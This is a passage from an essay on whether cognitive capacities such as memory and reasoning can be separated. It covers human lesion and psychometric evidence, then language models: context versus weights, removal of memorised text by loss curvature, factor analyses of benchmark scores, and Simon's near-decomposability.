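Lesions can also fail to reveal parts that exist. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and concludes that double dissociations in a modular system will typically not show what its modules are. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this on a larger scale in a simulated MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

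Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. A transistor that the chip needs only for *Donkey Kong* does something much simpler than run that game, such as helping to add binary digits. Calling it a *Donkey Kong* transistor, by the usual reasoning, would therefore be a mistake. The pattern of failures also doesn't reveal how engineers divide the chip into registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and a decoder for instructions.

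Other standard methods from neuroscience did little better. Some transistors switched on at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence correctly detected the registers' effect on the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

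Jonas and Kording warn against generalizing too readily from chips to brains. They say their lesions might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation, since a game uses so many at once. They also grant that destroying something larger, such as the whole graphics chip, might roughly show which parts do what, though they would not call that understanding. Brain injuries are usually more like losing a graphics chip than losing one transistor. Defining intelligence by a list of capacities also requires less than Jonas and Kording want, because we need to know which abilities can fail separately but not how the brain produces them.

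The cognitive scientist Nick Chater concludes that double dissociation is not a reliable general way to uncover cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each case on its merits and alongside other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative. For example, some brain-damaged patients can read most familiar words but struggle with invented ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading.

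By Chater's standard, the evidence from amnesia is fairly strong, because Martone and colleagues compared groups of patients with different diagnoses rather than picking people from the extremes of a bell curve. Animal experiments also support it. When Squire and colleagues damaged the hippocampus in rats and monkeys, the animals lost recent memories and kept older ones, as the human patients had.

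The evidence does not show how many memory mechanisms people have, since a network like Plaut's might produce the same results. It also does not show which capacities to list. The abilities to read concrete words and abstract words can also fail separately, but nobody would list each as a component of intelligence. A double dissociation can show that two capacities are different, but whether to list them separately depends on how many other abilities are associated with each.

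### Tests that measure several things at once

In the Tower of Hanoi, people move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With five discs this takes at least 31 moves. Oudman and colleagues describe a study in which amnesic patients practised the puzzle for two days and improved less than healthy people did. They may have improved less because the puzzle requires planning, which is often poor in Korsakoff patients, and because a plan is hard to follow if you forget it halfway. The result therefore does not necessarily show that amnesia impairs the learning of skills. In another study, a Korsakoff patient learned a three-disc version, which takes only seven moves, as quickly as healthy people did.

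No task uses only one function, so a low score does not show which function is responsible. Psychologists call this the task-impurity problem. Even in a simple test of inhibition, where people name the ink colour of a word for a different colour, scores also depend on how well people see colours, how fluently they read and how fast they speak.

Miyake and Friedman (2012), in *The Nature and Organization of Individual Differences in Executive Functions*, recommend measuring a function with several different-looking tasks that all require it, then extracting a factor from what the scores have in common. Reading speed might affect one task and hearing another, but neither would affect them all, so the factor should mostly exclude their influence. This works only if the tasks share little apart from the function of interest. If every test of working memory used numbers, the factor would also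 measure skill with numbers.

### Is fluid reasoning just working memory?

Kyllonen and Raymond Christal's *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?!* (1990) covers four studies with between 412 and 723 people each. The studies measured reasoning with various standard tests and working memory with six tasks. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* gives an example in which people see the letters H, N, C and are then told to add 4. The answer is L, R, G. Moving four places through the alphabet is easy, but people have to remember the letters they have already changed while they work on the next one.

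The factors for working memory and reasoning correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. Some of this correlation may arise because the tasks also tested other skills, such as arithmetic, that would help people on both kinds of task. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) points out that one of the reasoning tests asked for the average length of a working day when someone has worked 16½ hours over five days, while one of the working-memory tasks asked for calculations such as 8/4.

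In 2005 three groups of psychologists disagreed about how strongly working memory correlates with intelligence. Ackerman, Beier and Boyle, in *Working Memory and Intelligence*, combined 86 samples and found an average correlation of 0.479 after correcting for measurement error, which they considered far too low for the two to be the same. Kane, Hambrick and Conway replied with 14 data sets in which working memory and fluid intelligence factors correlated at 0.72 on average, with individual results ranging from 0.41 to 1.00. Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed Ackerman and colleagues' data with different statistical methods and got 0.85.

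These positions are far apart. Squaring the correlation between working memory and reasoning gives the proportion of variance they share, which is 23 percent for a correlation of 0.479, 52 percent for 0.72 and 72 percent for 0.85.

Task impurity can account for much of the gap. Suppose that the true correlation between the factors is 0.85, and that each test has a loading of 0.7 on its own factor. One working-memory test and one reasoning test will then correlate at

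0.7 × 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.42

Suppose that 80 percent of the variance in each test is reliable and the rest is measurement error. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of 0.8 × 0.8, which gives 0.42/0.8 = 0.52. This is close to the figure Ackerman and colleagues found, even though the factors correlate at 0.85. The correction removes only random error, while extracting factors also removes reliable variance that is specific to one test, such as variance due to familiarity with the alphabet.

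So the higher figures are better estimates of how closely the two functions are related, provided that the factors do not share something irrelevant, such as arithmetic. But even a correlation of 0.85 would leave more than a quarter of the variance unshared. Even a perfect correlation would not prove that the functions are the same. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly, but a person can lose one leg and keep the other.

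Experiments can get closer to cause and effect. Hagemann and colleagues had 60 people solve difficult matrix puzzles while doing one of four secondary tasks, each burdening a different part of working memory. Puzzle scores fell when the secondary task burdened the central executive, the part that is supposed to direct attention and control processing. This effect explained 15 percent of the variance in the scores. When the researchers used the same secondary tasks to disrupt tests of working memory itself, the effect explained 40 percent of the variance in those scores.

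This is good evidence that people use working memory to solve the puzzles. Hagemann and colleagues also infer that fluid intelligence must involve more than working memory, because the secondary tasks disrupted the puzzles so much less than the memory tests. That seems plausible, but the 15 percent figure depends on how demanding the secondary tasks were, so it doesn't measure how much of fluid intelligence consists of working memory. Harder secondary tasks might have produced a larger figure for both kinds of test. The effect on the puzzles might also have been smaller because people could stop and start more freely while solving them.

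Another approach is to test whether working memory matters more for harder puzzles, on the theory that they require people to hold more in mind. Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, simulated three models in which limited capacity caused differences in intelligence. Depending on details such as the difficulty of the puzzles, the models could produce almost any relation between a puzzle's demands on capacity and its correlation with working memory, so studies of this kind cannot settle whether limited capacity causes differences in intelligence.

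### Does training one improve the other?

If working memory limits reasoning, people who expand their working memory should become better at reasoning. Researchers have mostly tried to expand it with the dual n-back task. In a typical version, people watch a square jump around a screen while they hear a series of letters, and say whether each position or letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. The program increases the number of steps as they improve.

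Hagemann and colleagues describe an early study in which people who trained for 8 to 19 days then did better on tests of fluid intelligence than people who had not trained, and gains were larger after more training. But the comparison group did nothing in the meantime, so the trained group might have improved because they expected to, or because they had got used to working hard at tests.

Redick and colleagues (2013) ran a better-controlled trial. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, each lasting 30 to 40 minutes. A second group spent as long on a visual search task that also got harder as they improved, and a third did no training. Before, during and after the training, everyone took two tests of working memory, eight of fluid intelligence, and tests of vocabulary and general knowledge.

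Both trained groups became much better at the task they practised, but Hagemann and colleagues report that neither kind of training had a significant effect on any of the other tests. The n-back group's scores fell slightly on six of the eight tests of fluid intelligence. Hagemann and colleagues also report a meta-analysis of 87 studies with a similar pattern. Working-memory training improved scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on the trained tasks or very similar ones, by 0.3 on other working-memory tasks, and by less than 0.1 on tests of verbal and nonverbal ability, reading and arithmetic.

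The n-back group improved at the n-back task, but Redick and colleagues found no significant improvement on untrained tests of either reasoning or working memory. The group may have improved without expanding their working memory at all, for instance by finding a good strategy for the task. The trial therefore doesn't establish that working memory and reasoning are distinct, because it may not have tested what a larger working memory would do for reasoning. It does show that n-back scores are an impure measure of working memory, because people can raise them a great deal without improving on other tests of it.

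The meta-analysis is somewhat more informative because it did find a gain of 0.3 on other working-memory tasks. If that gain reflected a real increase in capacity, and reasoning rose with capacity as steeply as the correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 suggest, reasoning should have improved by about 0.2 to 0.25. It improved by less than 0.1, which counts against such a strong causal link. But some of the ability tests in the meta-analysis did not test fluid reasoning, and the gain on memory tasks might have come from strategies that work on several similar tasks.

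### How many executive functions are there?

Working memory is also central to a disagreement about executive functions. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, examined whether three of these functions are separable in 137 college students. *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function* describes the three as inhibition (stopping an automatic response), shifting (switching between two tasks) and updating (replacing information in working memory that is no longer relevant). To deal with task impurity, Miyake and colleagues used several tasks for each function and extracted a factor from each set.

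They found three factors that were distinct but substantially correlated, which is what "unity and diversity" refers to. *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning* gives the loadings of the nine tasks as 0.40 to 0.71. Squaring these shows that the factors accounted for between 16 and 50 percent of the variance in each task, so at least half of the variance came from something other than the function the task was supposed to measure.

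A later version of the model has one factor common to all nine tasks, plus separate factors for updating and shifting. Inhibition no longer has its own factor, because the common factor accounts for everything the inhibition tasks share. Miyake and Friedman interpret the common factor as the ability to keep a goal in mind. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information uptake* gives a simpler interpretation in its title. That interpretation fits Frischkorn and von Bastian's finding that general slowness was the better predictor of reasoning.

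Karr, Areshenkoff and Rast (2018) reviewed studies of 46 samples, with 9,756 people in total, and reanalysed the published summary data to see which models fit best. The models that researchers most often accepted varied with age, and those for preschool children had only one or two factors. In the reanalysis, models met the criteria for acceptance so seldom that Karr and colleagues suspect a publication bias towards models that fit well in small samples but may not replicate. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the three factors as established, because even if that model fits 137 students well, a different one might fit the next 137 better.

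Based on a meta-analysis, Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, also doubt the three-factor model and prefer a network of directly connected abilities. By contrast, Bandettini, Giofrè and colleagues (2025) combined studies of toddlers and preschool children and found a correlation of 0.66 between working memory and inhibition. They conclude that the two are closely related but distinguishable at that age. However, they included only studies that had used confirmatory factor analysis to identify the components, so any bias towards publishing well-fitting models would also affect their results.

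Inhibition may still be a real capacity despite these results. People do stop themselves from reading a word aloud when asked to name its colour, whether or not those who are good at this are also good at other inhibition tasks. The studies cast doubt on whether people differ in a general ability to inhibit, beyond whatever the common factor measures. A list of dimensions for comparing adults could therefore omit inhibition, but a list of what a person or machine must be able to do might still have to include it. Similarly, even if working memory and inhibition did form a single factor in preschool children, the children would still have to do two different things: remember the rule of a game and hold back the response that breaks it.

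## Do these functions separate in AI systems?

Neuropsychologists have to rely on brain damage from accidents, diseases and operations, whereas AI researchers can remove chosen parts of a language model, test what is left, then restore the original and try again. They can also compare the scores of many models, as psychologists do with people. But language models and people store information in different places, so "learning" and "memory" refer to different things in each.

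### Where a language model keeps information

A language model can draw on its weights, its context window and outside stores. The weights, usually fixed after release, hold what the model learned in training about grammar, facts and methods. The context window holds the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. Outside stores are files, databases and web pages, which usually affect an answer only if a program copies something from them into the context window. A model can name the capital of France from its weights. It can name the user's dog if the user mentioned the name earlier in the conversation, but in a new conversation it can do so only if a program saved the name and retrieves it.

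A person who hears the dog's name may remember it for years without any such arrangement. H.M. had largely lost this ability, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI systems that cannot continually learn suffer from "amnesia". The comparison is only partly right, because H.M. could still learn mirror tracing over several days, whereas a model with fixed weights keeps neither the facts nor the skills it picked up in an earlier conversation. The human division between memory for facts and memory for skills makes no difference here, because whether a model keeps information depends on where it was stored.

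"Learning" also covers two different processes. Training changes the weights in many small steps and needs a huge number of examples, while in-context learning needs only a few examples and doesn't change the weights. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts the capabilities of language models into groups, puts in-context learning under abstract reasoning and transfer. Burnell and colleagues classify it as learning, and Hendrycks and colleagues as working memory.

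Multiplying how much a system learns, L, by the share it retains, M, also works less well for language models than for people. If a lesson exists only in the context window, M is close to 1 while the text is there and 0 once it is gone, however large L was. If a program saved the lesson to a file, M depends on whether the system finds the file again. A low M suggests poor memory in a person, but in a language model it may only mean that nobody saved the conversation.

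### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses a strength in one area to compensate for a serious weakness in another. One example is using a very large context window in place of long-term storage, as with the 300-page manual that the assistant had forgotten by the next morning. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches an outside store and gives the model the passages it finds. They say this hides two weaknesses: models cannot reliably recall the facts in their weights, and they have no lasting, updatable memory of their experience.

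A component definition describes a function by what it achieves, so it shouldn't matter that a machine gets there by an unusual route. Some complaints about using long contexts as memory are only about the amount of computation required. A standard transformer, the design behind most language models, compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier one. Reading a log of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million comparisons. If the log grows by 10,000 tokens a day, reading all of it after thirty days takes about 45 billion, or 900 times as many. This is a good reason for engineers to want something better, but a system that needs this much computation to remember still has a memory.

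The more serious complaint is that long contexts fail on tasks that depend on information accumulated over days or weeks. If that is true, long contexts are not an adequate substitute for long-term storage, and evaluators can show this without looking inside the system.

Searchable notes have a different weakness, which is that the system may not know what to search for. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy in March and asks for a cake recipe in June. A search for "cake" may not find the note about the allergy, and the system has no reason to search for "allergy" without a reminder. Someone who remembered the allergy would probably think of it without being asked. Hendrycks and colleagues test for this by requiring a system to apply a user's preferences consistently and unprompted over time. Other items in their battery, such as recalling the main conflict in a film the user showed the system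 last weekend, are easier for a system with good notes.

Whether a contortion masks a missing function depends on which tests the system fails. A system that passed all the memory tests, including the unprompted ones, would have long-term memory for the purposes of a list of capacities, even if it consisted of a language model and a folder of text files. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system with its built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Krakauer, by contrast, compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write.

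The contortions do make diagnosis harder. If a system looks up every fact, a correct answer doesn't show whether its weights contain the fact, so an engineer who wants to know must repeat the test without the search tool. This is a reason to test the system with and without the tool, but its performance with the tool is still real.

### Removing memorised text from a model

Researchers at the company Goodfire looked for the parts of a model's weights used to recite memorised text, removed them, and tested what the model could still do (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025).

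Merullo and colleagues found these parts by measuring curvature. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token. If shifting the weights slightly in some direction makes the loss rise steeply, the curvature in that direction is high. Earlier research had associated memorised examples with high curvature, but the directions of high curvature differ from one example to another. Suppose one direction matters a little for all of 1,000 texts, with a curvature of 1 for each, and another matters only for reciting a single text, with a curvature of 100 for that text and 0 for the rest. The average curvature is 1 in the shared direction and 0.1 in the other. The researchers therefore expected the weights for reciting particular texts to lie in directions where the average curvature is low.

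Measuring every direction in a large model exactly would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation. A weight matrix W multiplies a list of incoming numbers a (the activations) to give a list of outgoing numbers. Let g be the list of gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each outgoing number changed slightly. Averaging over about 20 million tokens gives two matrices:

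A = average of aa′

G = average of gg′

Each matrix has perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. Each eigenvector has an eigenvalue, which measures how large the activations or gradients typically are in that direction. Pairing an eigenvector u of G with an eigenvector v of A gives a component uv′, which has the same shape as W. Its approximate curvature is λμ, the product of the two eigenvalues. W is a weighted sum of these components, so the researchers could rank them by curvature, keep the highest-ranked ones until they accounted for a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

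For example, if the eigenvalues are 3 and 1 for G and 4 and 1 for A, the four components have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first component has 60 percent of the total curvature, so a 60 percent threshold keeps only that component. Merullo and colleagues used the same threshold on two weight matrices in each of three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data.

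Before the edit, the model could reproduce the next 48 tokens of nearly all the memorised training passages in the test set when given the preceding 64. Afterwards it reproduced only 3.4 percent of them exactly. On famous historical quotations, where it had to supply the last eight tokens, its score fell from 99.9 to 16.1 percent. A rival method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn what to remove, suppressed the training passages about as well, but the model could still complete 60 percent of the quotations.

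Other abilities suffered much less:

| Kind of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions without a text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics that involves a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recitation fell partly because the test is strict. If the edit made the model get one token in twenty wrong, it would recite all 48 tokens correctly only 0.95⁴⁸, or about 9 percent, of the time. The quotations are better evidence because the same error rate would leave 66 percent of them intact, and only 16 percent survived.

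Guessing also slightly inflates the retention figures at the top of the table. One of the logic tasks asks whether a Boolean expression is true or false, so a model that had lost all ability would still score 50 percent by guessing. If it had scored 60 percent before the edit, it would retain 83 percent of its score. Guessing adds little to arithmetic scores. But guessing can't easily explain retention of 95 percent or more unless the model scored close to chance before the edit.

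### What the edit separated

The edit clearly separated recitation from logic, but its effects on the other tasks did not match the categories in either list of ten. Burnell and colleagues count arithmetic as reasoning, but the edit impaired arithmetic more than it impaired factual recall. In one school problem about sheep, the edited model worked through the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220. On a harder multiple-choice test, its mathematics score fell from 23.4 to 15.8 percent, while its computer science score stayed at about 26 percent.

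The model may have memorised many sums, much as a multiplication table stores answers, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to know which. An evaluator would be right to classify two-digit addition as memory only if the first explanation is correct.

The edit also damaged factual memory unevenly. The model still did well on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, but its score on a rarer one, companies and their chief executives, fell by 78 percent. Amnesia in people often follows a different pattern, destroying recent memories and sparing old ones.

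This pattern makes sense because the edit removes components that matter little on average, so it should most harm tasks that depend on rarely used components. Calling these "memory components" would repeat the mistake of naming the two sets of connections in Plaut's network after the tasks they affected. The experiment shows a single dissociation: the model's recitation depends on components that are mostly unnecessary for its logic. A double dissociation would also require an edit that damaged logic and spared recitation. That may be difficult because reciting a sentence probably also relies on the model's general machinery for language.

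The difference between questions with and without a supplied text is easier to interpret because the tasks are otherwise similar, and one trivia test appears in both forms. The edit left answers from the context window mostly intact and did more damage to answers from the weights, so the two can fail separately. The distinction between context and weights would be a better starting point for a list of model functions than the human distinction between short-term and long-term memory.

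The same method also worked on image classifiers that the researchers had forced to memorise by giving random labels to a tenth of the training pictures. After the edit, one classifier gave the random label for 3.5 percent of these pictures, down from 81.6 percent, and the true label for 66.5 percent, up from 10.5 percent. Its accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent, so in this case removing memorised material improved generalisation.

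These models are small, and larger ones might do arithmetic with more widely shared components. Merullo and colleagues also warn that memorised text may resurface after further training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how the loss curves in image-generating models when the input changes, rather than the weights. Curvature showed when a model had entered a memorising phase, but not how often it copied any particular picture. This counts against using curvature to decide whether a model has memorised a given item, but it doesn't contradict the results for language models, which concern averages over many texts.

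### Correlations across models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, ran the first large factor analysis of language models, treating them much like people taking an intelligence test. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They assigned each of twelve chosen tests to one of four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The scores all correlated positively and yielded a general factor, which according to Krakauer explained about 66 percent of the variance.

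The human categories below the general factor fitted less well, because knowledge merged with reading and writing. Some of the assignments of tests to categories are also debatable. For instance, Ilić and Gignac count a test of everyday common sense as a test of fluid reasoning. In it, a model has to choose the most likely continuation of a story about a dog avoiding a bath. A model trained on many stories about dogs might choose correctly without reasoning.

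Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) explained the scores better than one. There could still be a general factor above the three. But neither these three factors nor a merged knowledge-and-reading factor closely matches a list of ten cognitive functions.

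A more basic problem with treating models as if they were people is that hundreds of models may descend from a few base models, because developers often take an existing model and train it further (fine-tuning). Suppose half the models in a sample come from a base that scores 30 on each of two tests, and half from a base that scores 60 on each. Fine-tuning then changes each score independently, with a standard deviation of 5. Within each family, the two tests are unrelated. In the whole sample, the difference between the families contributes a covariance of 15² = 225, and each test has a variance of 225 + 25 = 250, so the correlation is 225/250 = 0.90. A factor analysis would find a strong general factor that reflects only which base each model came from.

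Removing near-duplicates does not solve this, because models with different names and sizes may still share an ancestor or much of their training data. Size also matters, since Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) scored higher on the general factor, although the benefit shrank as models grew. If developers spend more on some models than on others, and spending improves every ability, the abilities will correlate across models even if they are unrelated within any one model.

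### Is the general factor breaking up?

Krakauer's 19 models are all major releases, but the later ones tend to score higher on all five benchmarks, and release date accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in each. When he removed a linear trend over time, the leading dimension explained 77 percent of the variance instead of 90. Release date therefore explains only part of the correlation between benchmarks, and differences in model size and spending could also contribute.

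Krakauer's more striking claim is that the general factor has begun to break up, since its share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92 to 64 percent. But unrelated scores can produce a dimension that large in a small sample. Krakauer shuffled the scores 10,000 times to measure how large the leading dimension gets by chance. The threshold it exceeded in only 5 percent of shuffles was 45 percent of the variance with 22 models, 61 percent with eight and 64 percent with seven. The drop to 64 percent was found with only four models, for which the threshold would presumably be even higher, and he acknowledges that he couldn't run the test on so few.

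Even if the fall is real, it might not mean that models have begun to specialise. Once the best models score above 90 percent on a benchmark, their scores hardly differ, and the remaining differences may be mostly noise, which lowers correlations. The better evidence for a decline is a comparison of two groups of seven models, each released within about a year, on five benchmarks. The share fell from 92 to 77 percent, which is a smaller fall, and seven models is still a tiny sample.

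Krakauer also subtracts the leading dimension from the five scores and examines the correlations that remain. Seven of the ten are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign that improving one capability comes at the expense of another. However, the subtraction would produce nearly the same average without any such trade-off. The five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so after the subtraction each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero. If the remainders each have variance V and their average correlation is r, the variance of their sum is

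5V + 20rV = 0

and therefore r = −0.25. His average is almost exactly what the arithmetic requires.

The correlations that stay positive are between competition mathematics and advanced science questions, at 0.59, and between school arithmetic problems and writing short programs, at 0.53. If this pattern held up, it would split mathematics, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a single domain. But the correlation between competition mathematics and science fell from 0.92 in the earlier group of seven models to 0.13 in the later one, so the evidence is too unstable to justify redrawing the list yet.

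### Comparing models with the same ancestor

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of shared ancestry by comparing models fine-tuned from the same base. The data cover more than 1,500 models scored on six benchmarks. The study found three factors in a causal order: general problem solving affects the ability to follow instructions, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

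Jin and colleagues also tested part of this order by experiment. According to their project page, they fine-tuned three base models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose. Correlations alone can't provide this kind of evidence. But the researchers suggest that better instruction-following may have raised the scores without improving the models' mathematical ability. One possible reason is that the models began to give their answers in the required form. The mathematics test would then partly measure instruction-following, just as some tests of inhibition also measure reading speed.

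The method has limits similar to those of factor analysis. Several causal models fit the same scores equally well, and the method identifies only the group that contains the right one. It also assumes that causes never run in a loop, so it could not discover that two abilities improve each other, as mutualism proposes. When the researchers increased the number of base models from four to six, the first factor changed from general problem solving to a trade-off between general reasoning and following instructions, although the other two stayed much the same. The first item on a list of functions drawn from this study would therefore depend on which set of base models was used.

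### Can evaluators assume that a human list fits?

Many recent frameworks are still based on human cognition. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) takes its categories from human cognitive science and explicitly not from the architecture of language models. It also classified 15,934 research papers on language models and found that six of its categories each appeared in fewer than 2 percent of them. There may therefore be too little research on models to say whether many of the functions on any human list separate. Burnell and colleagues think that some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to artificial systems, and that these systems will probably have cognitive processes that people lack.

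We can still use a human list to say what a machine must be able to do. For example, we can require an assistant to remember what we told it last month, whether or not memory is a separate function inside the machine. But we can't assume that abilities which occur together in people will also occur together in models, or that they will fail together.

Evaluators rely on this assumption whenever they test one ability and infer another. A person who can work out how many sheep each city has, and knows which three numbers to add, can almost certainly add them. The edited model could do every step except the addition. An evaluator who saw only the wrong total might conclude that the model reasons badly, and would have to test addition separately to find the actual fault.

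## Is there one correct decomposition?

Even if the human list is wrong for a language model, there could be one correct list for people and another for models. Realists about cognitive categories think so, because they hold that some divisions match the way a mind works and that a good list follows them. In *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience*, Burnston describes this as the standard view in cognitive neuroscience. On this view, categories such as memory and attention are natural kinds, meaning groupings that exist whether or not anyone uses them, and they explain behaviour and correspond to activity in the brain. Pluralists think the right division depends on what we want to explain, so one mind can have several correct decompositions.

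### Rooms and cubicles

Realists need a way to tell a real division from an invented one. The best criterion so far is near decomposability, from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962). A system is nearly decomposable if its parts fall into groups, with strong interactions within a group and only weak ones between groups.

His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose there are four cubicles, P, Q, R and S, and that these numbers show how fast heat flows between each pair for every degree of difference in temperature:

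| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | – | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| **Q** | 9 | – | 1 | 1 |
| **R** | 1 | 1 | – | 8 |
| **S** | 1 | 1 | 8 | – |

If we group P with Q and R with S, the average interaction is 8.5 inside the groups and 1 across them. If we group P with R and Q with S instead, the average is 1 inside the groups and 4.75 across them. Someone who had never seen the building could therefore tell from the table that the thick wall separates P and Q from R and S.

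This grouping also helps with prediction. Suppose P starts at 30 degrees, Q at 10, R at 24 and S at 12. Within hours, P and Q will both be close to 20 degrees and R and S close to 18, almost as if the other room did not exist. Over several days, all four will drift to 19. How the rooms affect each other during those days depends almost entirely on their average temperatures, so starting P at 25 and Q at 15 would make hardly any difference. Simon's general claim is that the groups behave almost independently in the short run, and that in the long run each depends on the others only in an aggregate way. If memory and reasoning were related like this, psychologists could study how someone solves a puzzle and sum up their memory in one or two numbers.

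Now suppose the numbers were these:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | – | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| **Q** | 6 | – | 6 | 5 |
| **R** | 5 | 6 | – | 4 |
| **S** | 4 | 5 | 4 | – |

All three ways of dividing the cubicles into two pairs give an average of 5 inside the pairs and 5 across them. Separating S from the other three gives 5.7 inside and 4.3 across, which is only slightly better, so the system's four parts have no natural grouping.

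Simon gives a reason to expect minds to resemble the first table. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts each, and an unfinished assembly falls apart whenever the telephone rings. One builds each watch in a single run. The other builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and then joins ten larger units into a watch. If there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption at each part, the first completes only about 44 of every million watches he starts, whereas the second completes nine in ten of his units. Simon estimates that the first needs about 4,000 times as long per watch (an exact calculation gives about 2,000). A similar problem arises in evolution, so complex organisms probably developed from simpler forms that were already stable. Simon says nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, even though they are a vanishingly small share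 of the systems we can imagine.

The argument is weaker for language models. Training adjusts all of a model's weights together, and no part has to be stable on its own before the others exist.

Nobody has measured a table like this for the human mind, and test scores are a poor substitute. In the mutualism simulation with four groups of four abilities, each ability gets as much help from outside its group (0.02 from each of twelve abilities) as from inside it (0.08 from each of three), a total of 0.24 either way. The groups are therefore far from independent, even though the simulation's scores produced four factors, which makes it look nearly decomposable.

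Near-decomposability also doesn't determine how finely to divide a system. Simon admits that where we stop is somewhat arbitrary, since an astronomer may treat a whole star as a single unit, and a biologist may do the same with a cell or a protein. A building can be nearly decomposable into floors as well as into rooms. Similarly, one list of cognitive functions could have a single item for memory and another could separate storage from retrieval, and both might follow real boundaries.

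### Reasoning that can draw on any belief

Some mental processes seem unaffected by most of what a person knows. In a well-known illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after we measure them. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called such processes informationally encapsulated. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception consists of modules with this property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind*, encapsulation is one of nine features he considered typical of modules, along with others such as speed and a restriction to one kind of subject matter.

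Fodor argued that the central systems we use to decide what to believe are not modular, and he doubted that psychologists could explain them by dividing them up. Suppose a doctor wants to know why three patients have the same rash. The explanation might involve their medicines, a new washing powder, a school trip or the local plumbing, so she cannot rule out any of her beliefs as irrelevant in advance. How plausible an explanation seems also depends on how well it fits with everything else she believes.

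Defenders of massive modularity believe that even the systems responsible for thought are modular. One of them, the philosopher Peter Carruthers, replies that just because any belief might be relevant doesn't mean people consult all of them. Someone with 100,000 beliefs would have about five billion pairs to compare, so the mind must use shortcuts that examine only a few beliefs at a time. Carruthers regards this as a looser kind of encapsulation.

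He is surely right that reasoning has to be selective, but a decomposition needs fixed boundaries between subjects, and his reply does not provide them. The doctor combines medicine with plumbing today and may combine it with botany tomorrow. If we measured how strongly her beliefs about different subjects interact, the strongest interactions would differ from problem to problem, and the average over many problems might look more like the second table than the first.

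Fodor's argument is only a limited objection to component definitions. It counts against dividing reasoning by subject, for instance into mathematical reasoning and reasoning about people, but not against separating reasoning from memory. Reasoning can draw on anything in memory and still be a distinct function. Fodor distinguishes the general claim that the mind has faculties from the more specific claim that they are modules, and his argument about central systems applies only to the second.

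### Two correct analyses of one capacity

Pluralists can start from the philosopher Robert Cummins's account of explanation in *Functional Analysis* (1975). To explain a complicated capacity, he says, we break it down into simpler ones and show how they produce the whole when organised in the right way. A car factory can make cars even though no single worker can, because each worker does one simple job and the assembly line puts the jobs in order. A part's function, in Cummins's sense, is its contribution to whatever capacity we are explaining. For example, the heart pumps and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helps to explain how blood circulates.

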